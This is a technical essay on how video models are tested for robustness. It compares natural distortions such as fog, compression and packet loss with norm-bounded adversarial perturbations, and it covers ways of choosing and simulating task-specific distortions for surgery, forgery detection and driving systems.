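# Testing video models against natural and task-specific distortions

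## Natural distortions and norm-bounded perturbations of video

A video model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a sequence of frames and returns a label, a mask, a track, a score or a piece of text. Developers mostly train and test these models on clean footage, but deployed models receive footage degraded by rain, fog, smoke in an operating theatre, a smeared lens, lost network packets or compression by several platforms in turn. A distortion is any non-adversarial change of this sort that leaves the correct answer the same. Many papers call it a corruption or a perturbation. Testing a model against distortions means measuring how much of its accuracy it keeps when they are present.

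Much of the research on the reliability of vision models studies whether an opponent can compute a tiny change to the input that makes the model fail. *Instant Video Models* (2025), a paper on stabilizing the output of image networks run on video, notes that natural distortions have received less attention than these adversarial ones. The two lines of work share a vocabulary, and readers can easily mistake a result about one kind of distortion for a result about the other.

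### What a video model receives

A video file is compressed and stores most frames only as differences from neighbouring frames. A decoder rebuilds the full frames. The next steps are much the same for most classifiers, and *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) standardised them for thirty models. The software selects frames by a fixed rule, resizes and crops them, and rescales their colour values. It passes the resulting array, called a clip, to the model, which returns one score per class. If the software drew several clips from one video, it combines their scores into a single label.

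*Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early test set of distorted video, and its video lengths and model input sizes are typical. The models take 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. Half of the source videos come from Kinetics, a large collection of human action videos, and last six to ten seconds. A ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, so the model receives only about one in ten.

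Each of these steps can hide a distortion or make it worse. A glitch that falls between the sampled frames has no effect. Shrinking a high-definition frame to 224 pixels averages away much of the fine sensor noise, so noise added after shrinking is harsher than the same noise added before. When a video is scored on ten clips, the predictions from nine clean clips can outweigh the prediction from a damaged one. Yi and colleagues score a single clip for efficiency, and observe that accuracy depends heavily on clip length, frame rate and sampling method. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that published robustness figures may reflect such choices as much as the model's behaviour.

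The main video tasks differ in their outputs. In action recognition, the model returns one label for the clip, such as "hammer throw". A tracker returns a box around a given object in every frame. Segmentation assigns each pixel to an object or class, as when software outlines the instruments in surgical video. A forgery detector scores how likely it is that someone has manipulated the footage. A question-answering model takes a clip and a written question and returns a text answer.

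A distortion must leave the correct answer unchanged, but what this requires depends on the task. Adding rain to a video leaves the action label "hammer throw" correct but changes the answer to "What is the weather like?" Shifting the whole picture moves the correct bounding box with it. Heavy compression may remove the traces a detector uses to recognise a forgery, but the video is still forged.

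### Distortion families and average robustness

A distortion family is a set of changes that share a cause, such as fog of varying thickness, and differ only in their parameters. Formally, it is a function T(x, z) that turns a clean clip x into a distorted one, where z holds the parameters. For packet loss, z would contain the loss rate and the random choice of which packets go missing. Severity, often on a scale from 1 to 5, is a coarse summary of those parameters. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for images of traffic signs. Its T is a neural network that has learned how snow or rain changes a picture, and a bound on z sets the severity.

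Video adds families of distortion that still images do not have. Yi and colleagues class shot noise, rain, fog and changes in contrast, brightness and saturation as spatial, because each depends on a single frame. Motion blur, compression, bit errors, packet loss and frame-rate changes are temporal because they depend on a sequence of frames, and an error in one frame can corrupt the frames that follow.

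Robustness to distortions is then an average. Number the families k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write

R(f) = E[ s( f(Tₖ(x, z)), y ) ]

Here f is the model, y the correct answer and s the score, which for a classifier is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. E is the expected value over a randomly drawn family, its parameters, and a clip with its answer. Yi and colleagues define robustness in nearly this way and call it average-case performance. We can estimate the expectation, though not compute it exactly, by distorting a few thousand clips and counting the right answers.

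It is hard to choose the distribution from which to draw distortions. Different distortions affect a camera on a bus and a camera in an endoscope, and at different rates, so the same model will have a different R in each setting. Yi and colleagues had no particular deployment in view, so they gave twelve kinds of distortion and five severities equal weight. Their headline figure is therefore the expected accuracy if every kind and severity is equally likely, including packet loss and rain.

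### Norm balls and the worst case

Adversarial research puts a search in place of the draw. Let δ be an array with one number for every colour value in the clip, giving the amount by which that value changes. A norm measures the size of δ. In the standard definitions, which Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, set out for images, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. The norm ball of radius ε around a clip x contains every clip x + δ for which the size of δ is at most ε. Worst-case accuracy is

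W(f) = E[ min s( f(x + δ), y ) ]

where the minimum runs over all δ of size at most ε, and the expected value runs over clips only. One failing point anywhere in the ball brings the score for that clip to zero, however improbable the point. Researchers keep the radius small so that the change is hard to see. A common limit is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm: no colour value may move by more than 8 grey levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

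A worked example shows how badly this ruler can fit a natural distortion. Take a colour clip of 16 frames, each 224 by 224 pixels, and brighten it by 10 grey levels. Suppose that no value was above 245, so that none hits the ceiling. The number of values that change is

16 × 224 × 224 × 3 = 2,408,448.

Brightening a clip by 10 levels out of 255 changes each pixel value by about 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the L-infinity size of the change, and it puts the brightened clip outside the usual ball of radius 8/255, or about 0.031, even though a viewer would barely notice the difference. The clip has 2,408,448 values, so the L2 size is 0.039 times the square root of that number, or about 61.

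An attack could instead move every value by the full 8 levels, up or down, in whatever pattern does the most damage. Its L2 size would be about 49. This change is smaller than the brightening in both norms, yet it may well flip the model's answer. Turning a black square of 35 by 35 pixels white in one of the sixteen frames again gives an L2 size of about 61, but the L-infinity size is 1, the largest possible. Jere and colleagues make the same point with still images, where an evenly noisy picture and a picture with a patch stuck on it can lie at exactly the same L2 distance from the original and look nothing like each other.

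Motion increases the measured distance further. When a camera shakes by a pixel, or a player replaces a lost frame with the previous one, pixel values along every sharp moving edge can change by most of the brightness range. The distance in either norm is then large, although the video still shows the same action, such as a hammer throw.

The choice between measuring the average and the worst case is separate from the choice between a family of distortions and a norm ball. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) averages over balls of several norms by drawing noise from them at random. One can also look for the worst member of a family. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues do this in training by searching over z for the snow or rain that most confuses the classifier, and some evaluators do it in testing by scoring a video on its worst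 frame.

A sampled average is also easier to compute than the exact worst case, and it comes with a margin of error that shrinks as the tester adds clips. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) points out that finding the exact worst case means solving an NP-hard problem for every test point. In practice, researchers run an attack instead, and if it fails, a stronger attack might still have succeeded.

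### Why neither kind of robustness implies the other

A model that answers correctly throughout the 8/255 ball around a clip may still fail on the brightened clip, which lies outside that ball. Likewise, a model that answers correctly on 99.9 per cent of distorted clips may still fail on a particular pattern of changes in 2.4 million dimensions that an attacker can compute but random fog or packet loss would practically never produce. Although neither kind of robustness guarantees the other, training for one might still improve the other. Experiments on this, nearly all of them on still images, give mixed results.

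Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, found that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained image classifiers on five groups of animals, hardening some against common distortions and others against attacks, and compared how much accuracy each kept. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found more of a link. Training against attacks also helped with many distortions, but it made models markedly worse on images with fog or altered contrast. Training on random noise helped moderately against attacks.

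That pattern is more plausible than plain independence. Random noise changes each value slightly and separately, much like perturbations in a small norm ball, while fog and contrast loss cause large, coordinated changes across the whole frame. If that pattern holds, norm-based training should help with distortions that resemble its perturbations and do little, or some harm, with others.

Later results are mostly consistent with this. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained one traffic-sign classifier on clean images and another against L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. In the most severe rain, the ordinary model got 57.9 per cent right and the adversarially trained one 54.0 per cent, averaged over five training runs. A model trained on the worst rain its generator could produce reached 62.8 per cent. The networks are small, the images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the four-point gap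 is modest, but there is no sign that training against L-infinity perturbations helped in severe rain.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tries to prove that networks from a verification competition, some of them adversarially trained, keep the same answers when the camera tilts by up to five degrees. The proof succeeded for only 5 per cent of handwritten digits and 10 per cent of small photographs.

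Adversarial training can also improve robustness to natural distortions, in at least one case. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024), a driving model trained against attacks on its separate modules did better than the same model without this training under six natural distortions, including snow, frost and reduced contrast. An evaluator has to test each family of distortions separately to find out whether the training helped.

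Training a model to handle one distortion does not always help it handle another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes image models tuned on either blurred or noisy pictures. Each model improved on new pictures with the distortion it was tuned on, but did no better or worse on the other.

### Current norm-based practice

VCR-Bench (unrelated to the video-reasoning benchmark of the same name) shows how researchers now test video classifiers against attacks. It covers 30 models and 14 attacks, and its main experiments use 100 Kinetics videos, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 for attacks that have full access to the model. In the published results for 19 of the models, UniFormerV2 has the highest clean accuracy, 87 per cent, but falls to 27 per cent under attack. TAdaFormer is the most robust, falling from 80 to 40 per cent. With 100 videos,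 the sampling error alone is several points, so differences between neighbouring ranks mean little. The benchmark does not score models on fog or packet loss, and it includes blur and compression only as defences, applied to a clip to try to remove the attack.

Researchers have applied the same practice to language models that take video as input. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) ran adversarial classification tests on several of them, and most did worse than on clean clips. The largest drop, averaged over four measures of classification quality, was 7.5 percentage points.

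### What a norm-based guarantee covers

An attack can only show that a model fails, whereas a guarantee proves that no change within a stated set alters the model's answer for a given clip. The person doing the proof chooses the set, so one might hope to include natural distortions in it.

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) made an early attempt. Its classifier uses a convolutional network to extract features from each frame and a recurrent network to follow them over time. The videos come from UCF101, a collection of human actions. The paper measures the size of a change on the optical flow, which records how far each point in the picture appears to move from one frame to the next. It then looks for the maximum safe radius, the distance from the video's own flow to the nearest flow that makes the classifier err. The paper also extends the idea to conditions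 that occur in real filming. It gives a bound for brightness on one video, of a hammer throw. For occlusion, where something blocks part of the view, it argues by analogy and computes no bound.

Such a result holds only for one model and one video, under every change up to the certified size, so it does not cover a version brightened beyond the bound or another video of a hammer throw. It also gives no estimate of how often either will occur.

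Newer tools give guarantees for changes to the pixel values themselves. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) represents a set of videos by an anchor, which is the clean clip, and a list of directions in which the clip may vary, with limits on how far. The software passes the whole set through the network layer by layer to compute a region that contains every possible output. If the correct class scores highest everywhere in that region, the clip is verified. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the region overestimates the possible outputs by design and may include wrong ones that no video in the set produces. In a test on ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits, the tool verified seven and left three unknown at each of the L-infinity limits 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255.

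Those seven certificates cover a natural distortion, uniform brightening, but only up to 3 grey levels. Brightening the clip by 10 levels takes it outside the ball. The representation could handle that case with less computation, since uniform brightening is a single direction of variation and needs no ball, but the published video test uses only balls. Fog, rain and packet loss are harder to express because their effects on the pixels do not follow a few straight lines.

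Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, object to the norm ball for a related reason. It lets every pixel in every frame change independently, whereas real changes to a scene persist from frame to frame. Their method links the changes in consecutive frames, which leaves fewer free variables and allows tighter proofs. Even so, they had to shrink UCF101 to five classes and frames of 32 by 32 pixels for their action-recognition test. The model is right on 74 per cent of those clips, and the method could certify 62 per cent of answers against a persistent patch that changes pixel values by at most 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a fortieth of one grey level. At 0.001, or about a quarter of a grey level, the certified share fell to 19 per cent. Varghese and colleagues regard formal verification of large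 video transformers, the kind of model that leads most current rankings, as an open problem.

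## Choosing the distortions that a task calls for

A model's average robustness depends on which distortions the evaluator uses and how often. Many evaluators borrow a general-purpose list. In *SAM 2 in Robotic Surgery*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a segmentation model on surgical images with 18 distortions from a standard image benchmark. The set includes snow and frost, which never occur in endoscopy, and leaves out surgical smoke and bleeding, although its fog and spatter look a little like them. Including snow and frost changes the result only slightly. At the highest severity, the model's average overlap with the correct tool outlines is 77.6 per cent with them and 76.5 per cent without them. The omissions matter more, because a good average over the other distortions doesn't show that the model can handle blood on the lens.

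An evaluator can build a better list in five steps:

1. Follow the video from the scene to the model and note what can go wrong on the way.
2. State what evidence in the video the task relies on.
3. Check that each distortion leaves the correct answer alone.
4. Record how common and how costly each family of distortions is.
5. Set some families aside for a final test.

### From the scene to the model

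The path has eight stages, and each can introduce faults. In the scene, rain, smoke or darkness hides things. The lens can be dirty, scratched, fogged or out of focus. The sensor adds noise in low light, turns very bright areas plain white, and skews fast objects if it reads the picture line by line. The encoder discards fine detail to save space. The network loses packets or delivers them late, and a platform such as TikTok or WhatsApp resizes and re-encodes whatever users upload. The decoder has to fill in missing data, often by repeating an earlier frame. Finally, the frame sampler may skip the frames needed for the task.

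It helps to sort the list by cause. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that many distortions look alike but arise at different stages. A blurry picture may come from poor focus, a wet lens or heavy compression. A lens can stay wet for minutes, whereas compression blur tends to get worse when the scene moves, so the two need different test clips.

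A safety engineering method called HAZOP makes such a list depend less on memory. Engineers divide a system into parts and apply a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse", to each part. *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, applies this method to computer vision. It splits the path from the light sources to the algorithm into seven places, described by 52 parameters. For instance, applying "more" to the intensity of a light source gives overexposed objects. With 17 guide words, the team had 884 combinations to consider, and after a year they had listed 947 hazards.

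Such a list needs cutting down. For stereo vision, which works out depth from two cameras, six experts judged 289 of the hazards relevant and 552 irrelevant, and could not decide on 106 from the test data alone. They then searched three popular test sets for the relevant hazards. KITTI, a driving set, contained the most, with only 76. All six algorithms they tried made 1.05 to 2.23 times as many errors in the regions the experts had marked as hazardous as over the whole image.

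The scheme does not list an encoder, a network or a platform separately, and the stereo example leaves out earlier frames, so a video evaluator has to add these. For the stream of frames, "less" could mean a low frame rate, "late" a delayed frame, and "before/after" frames in the wrong order.

In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) start from thirty known causes of trouble in car cameras. They give each relevant cause a few states, such as no, light or heavy scratching on a lens, and note which causes tend to occur together. The six causes linked to everyday use would yield 144 combinations, of which 108 are possible. The five groups of causes have 252 situations in total, and taking one from each group would produce more than 80 million combinations. The researchers leave choosing among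 these to later work. This is a position paper, and its expert advice is illustrative.

They exclude any cause that only changes the frame rate or loses frames, reasoning that it does not alter the content of the picture. That is reasonable for a detector that looks at single images, but for a video model it would remove many of the temporal distortions.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 similarly derives tests from hazards. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), engineers define where and when the system will operate, identify conditions that could trigger a failure, and turn these into test scenarios. They base the pass mark on what the vehicle does, so failing to detect a pedestrian matters because the car then fails to brake.

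### The evidence the task uses

The same distortion can have little effect on one task and make another impossible, depending on what the model needs from the video. Most tasks rely on texture, location, the order of events, or duration. A forgery detector may need faint texture, while a tracker needs location. Telling "opening a jar" from "closing a jar" depends on the order of events, and judging whether a car waited long enough at a junction depends on duration. Dropping every second frame leaves the texture of the remaining frames intact, but it doubles the apparent speed if the software plays them at the original frame rate.

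Compression makes surgical instruments harder for a model to segment by blurring their edges, though a person could still outline them. Under the heaviest JPEG compression, the overlap that Yu and colleagues measured fell from 90.2 to 65.2 per cent. A sensible response is to find out how much compression is acceptable for the task. *Task-Aware Bitrate Thresholds for Codec-Robust Ultrasound Segmentation* (2026) does this for medical ultrasound by setting a minimum safe bitrate for each of three compression formats. The older H.264 format needed 82 per cent more data than the newer AV1 for the same overlap.

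Compression destroys the evidence that some forgery detectors rely on. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested WaveRep, which looks for faint traces that video generators leave in fine detail. Before compression, it ranked a random fake above a random real video 93 per cent of the time, but within five rounds of re-encoding it was close to chance. Retraining cannot recover a trace that the encoder has deleted. Another detector, D3, which follows how image features change from frame to frame, stayed near 69 per cent on the same measure throughout. The evaluator should therefore name the evidence that the model uses, since a different detector for the same task may withstand the same compression.

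The right label for a forged video is still "forged" after the trace of the forgery is gone. If the system can answer "cannot tell", the evaluator should decide before the test whether that answer counts as an error.

### Whether the correct answer survives

The evaluator has to check each change against the task's labels to confirm that it preserves the answer. Time reversal, for example, often changes the answer. In *Retro-Actions*, Price and Damen (2019) went through the labels of two video datasets by hand. One of them, Something-Something, has 174 classes of simple actions with objects, and only 34 keep their label when the clips run backwards. Another 32 take on the label of a different class. For example, "moving something closer to something" becomes "moving something away from something". A further 28 become plausible actions that the dataset has no label for, and the remaining 80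 look unrealistic, such as a thrown object rising from the floor by itself.

Mirroring is much safer, but it still swaps six classes, including pushing something from left to right. *TT-VidT* (2026) lists similar pairs for upside-down video, where "moving something up" becomes "moving something down". These are errors in the test itself, because a model that correctly reports the new action would be marked wrong.

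Price and Damen also showed 257 people an ordinary clip and a reversed one and asked which was the better example of an action. In 86 of the 88 classes that Price and Damen had judged reversible, people showed no clear preference. An automatic method, which ran reversed clips through a trained classifier and inferred the new label from the predictions, did less well. It wrongly assigned labels to 69 of the 108 Something-Something classes that had no valid label after reversal.

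When a distortion changes the correct answer, the evaluator can relabel the clip or leave it out. For questions about reversed videos, *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) uses the new answer where it is certain and excludes questions whose new answer is not among the options. Relabelled clips are a good test of whether a model attends to order, but they do not belong in a robustness average.

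Truncated clips need to be checked one by one because the cut can remove the event being tested. If someone opens a jar in the first two seconds of a ten-second clip, cutting those seconds leaves only a person holding an open jar. Packet loss or sparse sampling can accidentally have the same effect. The evaluator can mark when the decisive event happens and confirm that at least part of it is still visible. Clips that fail this check may still reflect a real fault in the deployed system and are best reported separately as lost evidence.

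Distortions that move points within the frame can leave boxes and masks misaligned with the picture. Yu and colleagues dropped elastic distortion, which stretches a picture like a rubber sheet, because the masks would no longer have matched. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a test of drones that search for missing people, changes only appearance, except for a water ripple that shifts points by at most about 1.4 pixels in an image 4,000 pixels wide, far less than the size of a person. The alternative is to warp the mask in the same way as the picture.

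A severe distortion can also remove the information needed to answer correctly. For example, thick enough fog can completely hide a pedestrian who is still in the scene. Automatic measures of image quality only partly detect this problem. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) compared thirteen such measures with labels of whether test images were valid. On an industrial dataset, the best measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the labels, while SSIM, a widely used measure of similarity, had a correlation of 0.54. People still need to check a sample from each family of distortions, especially at the highest severity.

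### How common and how costly each family is

A list of possible faults does not show how often they occur, but some field figures exist for surgery. *Quantifying lens obstructions in minimally invasive surgery* (Łącki, Kalia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed five studies of keyhole operations. The surgeon's view was obstructed between 3.5 and 15 times per operation on average, and was poor for 19 to 52 per cent of the time. Only one of the studies separated the causes, attributing 53 per cent of obstructions to smoke, 34 per cent to fogging and 12 per cent to blood. That is weak evidence for exact weights, but enough to put smoke near the top of the list.

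A rare distortion can be more dangerous when it occurs than a common one. In the US Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, which gives yearly averages for 2019 to 2023, rain was present in 77 per cent of weather-related crashes. Fog, smoke and other causes of low visibility were present in only 4 per cent, but these crashes caused 13 per cent of the deaths. There were about 15 deaths per thousand crashes in low visibility, compared with 5 in rain. The AAA Foundation, a road-safety body, found in older US data that fog was the only weather condition with a clearly higher death rate per crash than clear weather.

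These figures describe crashes by human drivers, some of which happened because roads were wet. They do not measure how often fog appears in a car's camera footage, so the evaluator of a driving assistant also needs the hours that cars using it spend in each kind of weather. At this stage, the evaluator need only record frequency and severity of harm in separate columns, and can decide how to combine them once there are results.

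Without such records, a test result does not predict how often a model will fail in actual use. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes its own test set as "not an estimate of natural failure prevalence".

### Families to hold out

Developers will usually train on some of the distortions in the list. A final test that uses the same ones measures how well the model learned them, but not how it will handle a fault that nobody foresaw. The evaluator should therefore keep a few families of distortions out of both training and tuning.

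Holding back only the highest severity from training is a weaker test. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their person detectors on mildly darkened images and tested them on much darker ones. The share of people found rose by 6 to 19 percentage points, but the gain did not carry over to real night-time pictures.

A held-out family should also differ substantially from the training families. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of models that count people in crowds, checks its distortions for overlap by measuring how similarly each pair ranks the models. Of 253 pairs, only one had a correlation above 0.9, and seven more were between 0.8 and 0.9. If two families overlap this much, training on one and holding out the other is a weak test of whether a model can handle new kinds of distortion.

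Distortions that look similar can affect a model differently, so testing one may not cover the other. In AegisBench, the strongest smoke and the strongest dust reduce contrast by almost the same amount, but on one dataset the same detector found 39 per cent of people in the smoke and only 6 per cent in the dust.

### Three systems side by side

The table applies the procedure to three systems. Entries without a figure are engineering judgements, which an evaluator would replace with records from the system being tested.

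| | Surgical-tool segmenter | Forged-video detector on a social platform | Driving assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Outline of each instrument | Score for how likely the video is forged | Position of road users, and warnings |
| Scene and lens | Smoke, blood, fogged lens | Hunting autofocus, colour fringes | Rain, fog, low sun, dirt, windscreen distortion |
| Sensor | Dim light, glare from metal | Noise in low light, skewed fast objects | Noise at night, glare from headlights |
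| Encoder, network and platform | Compression, packet loss if the hospital streams the video | Repeated re-encoding and resizing, changed frame rate | Compression or lost data between camera and computer |
| Decoder and sampler | Repeated or late frames | Sampling that misses a short edited passage | Dropped or late frames |
| Main evidence | Location and edges | Fine texture, changes from frame to frame | Location, order and timing |
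| Effect of compression | Nuisance, until the edges disappear | Destroys fine traces of generation | Nuisance, but small distant objects suffer first |
| Check on the answer | Any warp must move the mask too | Trimming can remove the forged part | Mirroring swaps left and right; fog can hide a pedestrian completely |
| Frequency | Poor view for 19 to 52 per cent of operating time | Re-encoding is routine; the number of reposts varies | Depends on region, season and hours driven |
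| Cost of an error | An instrument in the wrong place | A false accusation, or a fake that spreads | A collision, or needless braking |
| Possible held-out family | Blood on the lens | A platform absent from training | Blowing dust |

The camera faults in the middle column matter because they affect genuine videos. Liu and colleagues found that the rate at which D3 wrongly flagged real videos was 39 percentage points higher for videos with such faults than for ordinary ones. An evaluator who distorts only the fake videos would miss this increase.

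### DeepBench

Drawing up such a list takes time and expertise. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, use GPT-4o for part of the work. Their software, DeepBench, gives it a short description of a domain and a fixed list of 16 image changes, including blur, noise, rotation, rain and clouds. GPT-4o picks the changes that suit the domain and gives a reason for each. DeepBench then applies these changes to test images and scores the models being tested.

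The score is an average over images and distortions:

error(f, D) ≈ (1 / mK) Σᵢ Σₖ [ f(c(xᵢ, θₖ)) ≠ yᵢ ], with θₖ drawn from p(θ | D)

Here f is the model and D the domain. There are m images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and K settings θₖ of the distortion function c. The square bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With 1,000 images and 20 settings, the software makes 20,000 predictions and reports the share that are wrong. This share is one minus the average robustness R defined earlier, except that the distribution p(θ | D) is now specific to the domain D.

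Only the distribution of distortions is specific to the domain. Suppose a model errs on 10 per cent of rainy images and 50 per cent of foggy ones. Its overall error rate is 30 per cent if the two are equally common, but 14 per cent if one image in ten is foggy and the rest are rainy. GPT-4o helps choose which distortions to include, but the procedure doesn't measure how often they occur.

For images without labels, DeepBench measures how often a distortion changes the model's own answer. This flip rate takes little compute and mostly followed accuracy closely in the experiments. But a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the distortion still counts as stable.

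To check the choices, the team repeated each request ten times and kept the distortions chosen in a majority of the runs. They also listed obviously suitable and clearly implausible choices. Rain had to appear for driving and never for medical images, and clouds had to appear for satellite pictures and never for factory parts. GPT-4o met all of these rules. The repetition is limited evidence that the choices are good, because the team set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. Ten similar answers would be expected at that setting even if the choices were poor.

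The team then compared CLIP, ALIGN and SigLIP, three models that match images with text. In the table, clean accuracy gives equal weight to every class. Relative error is a model's error on distorted images divided by CLIP's, averaged over the distortions, so a figure above 1 means the model did worse than CLIP.

| Domain | Clean accuracy: CLIP | Clean accuracy: ALIGN | Clean accuracy: SigLIP | Relative error: ALIGN | Relative error: SigLIP |
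|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 74% | 86% | 80% | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Handheld photos of food | 86% | 65% | 53% | 1.92 | 2.21 |
| Factory products | 80% | 80% | 71% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Medical images | 97% | 71% | 59% | 2.64 | 3.42 |
| Facial expressions | 60% | 65% | 58% | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| Satellite and aerial images | 85% | 75% | 76% | 1.75 | 1.77 |

CLIP has the lowest error under distortion in all six domains. In driving, its lead is slight, though it is the least accurate of the three models without distortion. The gap on medical images is large because SigLIP was already far behind on clean ones; the distortions add as much error for CLIP as for SigLIP. The medical task is also easier than it sounds, because the models only had to identify the kind of image, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram, not make a diagnosis.

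Rankings among seven versions of CLIP also changed with the domain. ViT-B/32 had the lowest relative error in driving, at 0.84, but on medical images its error was 1.32 times that of the reference version. This supports testing a model in the domain where it will be used, but the images and labels changed along with the distortions, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o's tailored lists were responsible. A fairer test of the tailoring would apply distortions from both a tailored and a generic list to the same images.

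DeepBench has three further limits for an evaluator of video:

- It works on still images, so packet loss, dropped frames and changed frame rates are missing. Koddenbrock and colleagues name distortions over several frames as future work.
- GPT-4o can only choose from the list. If surgical smoke is not on it, no description of an operating theatre will produce it.
- The checks cover consistency and plausibility. Nobody compared the choices with faults recorded in the field.

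Another problem is that the request is for "augmentation recommendations", which are changes useful in training and differ from the faults a camera will meet. GPT-4o's justification for mirroring faces, for example, was that it would make the dataset more diverse. The request also leaves out the check on the answer. An elastically warped knee X-ray is still a knee X-ray, but the warp could change the width of the joint, which doctors use to grade arthritis. A language model is more useful for suggesting faults that the evaluator forgot, provided the question is open-ended and a person checks the replies.

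### Starting from field data

Some recent work measures the distortions that real platforms introduce. Liu and colleagues uploaded real videos to six platforms and recorded the compression format, resolution and frame rate of the versions they got back. WhatsApp returned H.264 video at up to 720 lines and 60 frames per second, while TikTok used the newer HEVC format at up to 1,080 lines. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) estimates a platform's compression and resizing from a small set of uploads, then applies the same settings to videos that were never uploaded. Both methods show what kinds of distortion occur in practice, but not how often they occur. Liu and colleagues, for example, chose for themselves how many of their videos to re-encode once, five, ten or twenty times.

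If an operator has footage from a working system but no record of its faults, software may be able to infer them. *Robust-GCD* (2026) flags unlabelled images that have an unusual amount of fine detail compared with clean ones, then searches 18 families of synthetic distortion for the one that best matches the flagged images. The method handles still images and can only find families in its library. But unlike GPT-4o, which works from a description, it starts from images the system has received.

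Agencies send out search drones after floods, wildfires, storms and earthquakes, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani based the nine distortions in AegisBench on those events, though they did not take the severities from measurements of real incidents. For darkness, they also tested on 300 real night-time drone images. None of the three detectors found anyone in the darkest synthetic setting, and they found 2 of the 759 people in the real images.

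## Generating distorted clips and setting their severity

After listing the distortions, the evaluator applies them to clean clips. Doing this in software produces paired clips, a clean and a distorted version of the same scene with the same correct answer, so the evaluator can trace a change in the model's output to the distortion. Software also lets the evaluator set how strong the distortion is. However, the distorted clips may not resemble anything a camera would record.

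### Persistence and flicker

Most distortion software is made for still images, and the easy way to use it on video is to run it on each frame separately. The software then draws new random numbers each time, so a raindrop on the lens jumps to a new place in every frame. In *Robust Test-Time Video-Text Retrieval*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to an earlier test set for video-text retrieval, the task of matching videos with written descriptions. Most of that set's visual distortions were image effects applied frame by frame, including JPEG compression, a still-image format. Their own benchmark, MLVP, generates each effect once per video and carries it through all the frames.

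Keeping a distortion the same in every frame is right for a dirty lens but doubtful for noise. MLVP adds the same pattern of random noise to every frame, whereas *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025), a test set for models that estimate motion and depth, draws new noise for every image. Real sensors produce both kinds, since defective pixels stay in place while the grain in a dim picture changes from frame to frame. Zhang and colleagues say they are simulating low light, so new noise in each frame would have been more realistic.

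Using the same noise pattern in every frame or drawing a fresh one for each frame can affect which model looks better. Let n be a noise pattern with standard deviation σ, and let x₁ and x₂ be neighbouring clean frames. A model that subtracts neighbouring frames to find motion cancels a frozen pattern, because (x₁ + n) − (x₂ + n) = x₁ − x₂. With fresh noise, the difference contains noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4σ. The frozen pattern is worse for a model that averages 16 frames of a still scene, because averaging reduces fresh noise to σ/4 but leaves frozen noise at σ.

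Simulated weather in a video has to move from frame to frame. Oei and colleagues simulate snowflakes that travel through three-dimensional space, so near flakes cross the picture faster than distant ones. MLVP scrolls a flat layer of flakes down the picture at constant speed. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (Yi, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tests models that compare two frames to estimate how each point moved. It keeps the direction of the snowfall the same in both frames but draws new flakes, so no flake can be followed from one frame to the next.

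How an effect moves when the camera turns also matters. Dirt on the lens stays in the same part of the picture, while fog and shadows shift with the scene. MLVP's fog is one cloudy pattern fixed to the frame, so in a panning shot it would behave more like dirt.

Motion blur should depend on how the scene moves. MLVP estimates the movement between frames and blurs fast regions more. Yi, Shi and colleagues imitate a camera shutter more closely by taking video shot at 240 frames per second, interpolating it to 960, and averaging between 7 and 31 consecutive frames. The longest average covers 32 milliseconds, nearly the whole interval between frames at 30 frames per second.

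### Damage to the compressed stream

Damage to one frame of a compressed video spreads to the frames that depend on it. To reproduce this, the evaluator has to encode the video, corrupt the encoded data, and decode the result. Painting grey blocks on a decoded frame damages only that frame.

To test compression, Zhang and colleagues encode the whole video with H.264 at a chosen bitrate, then decode it before picking frames for the model. Yi, Shi and colleagues also corrupt bits in the encoded file using a filter in FFmpeg, a standard video tool. They call the result a diagnostic stand-in for transmission faults, not a recording of any real link. Simulating the network itself requires a more complex setup.

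### Before or after sampling and resizing

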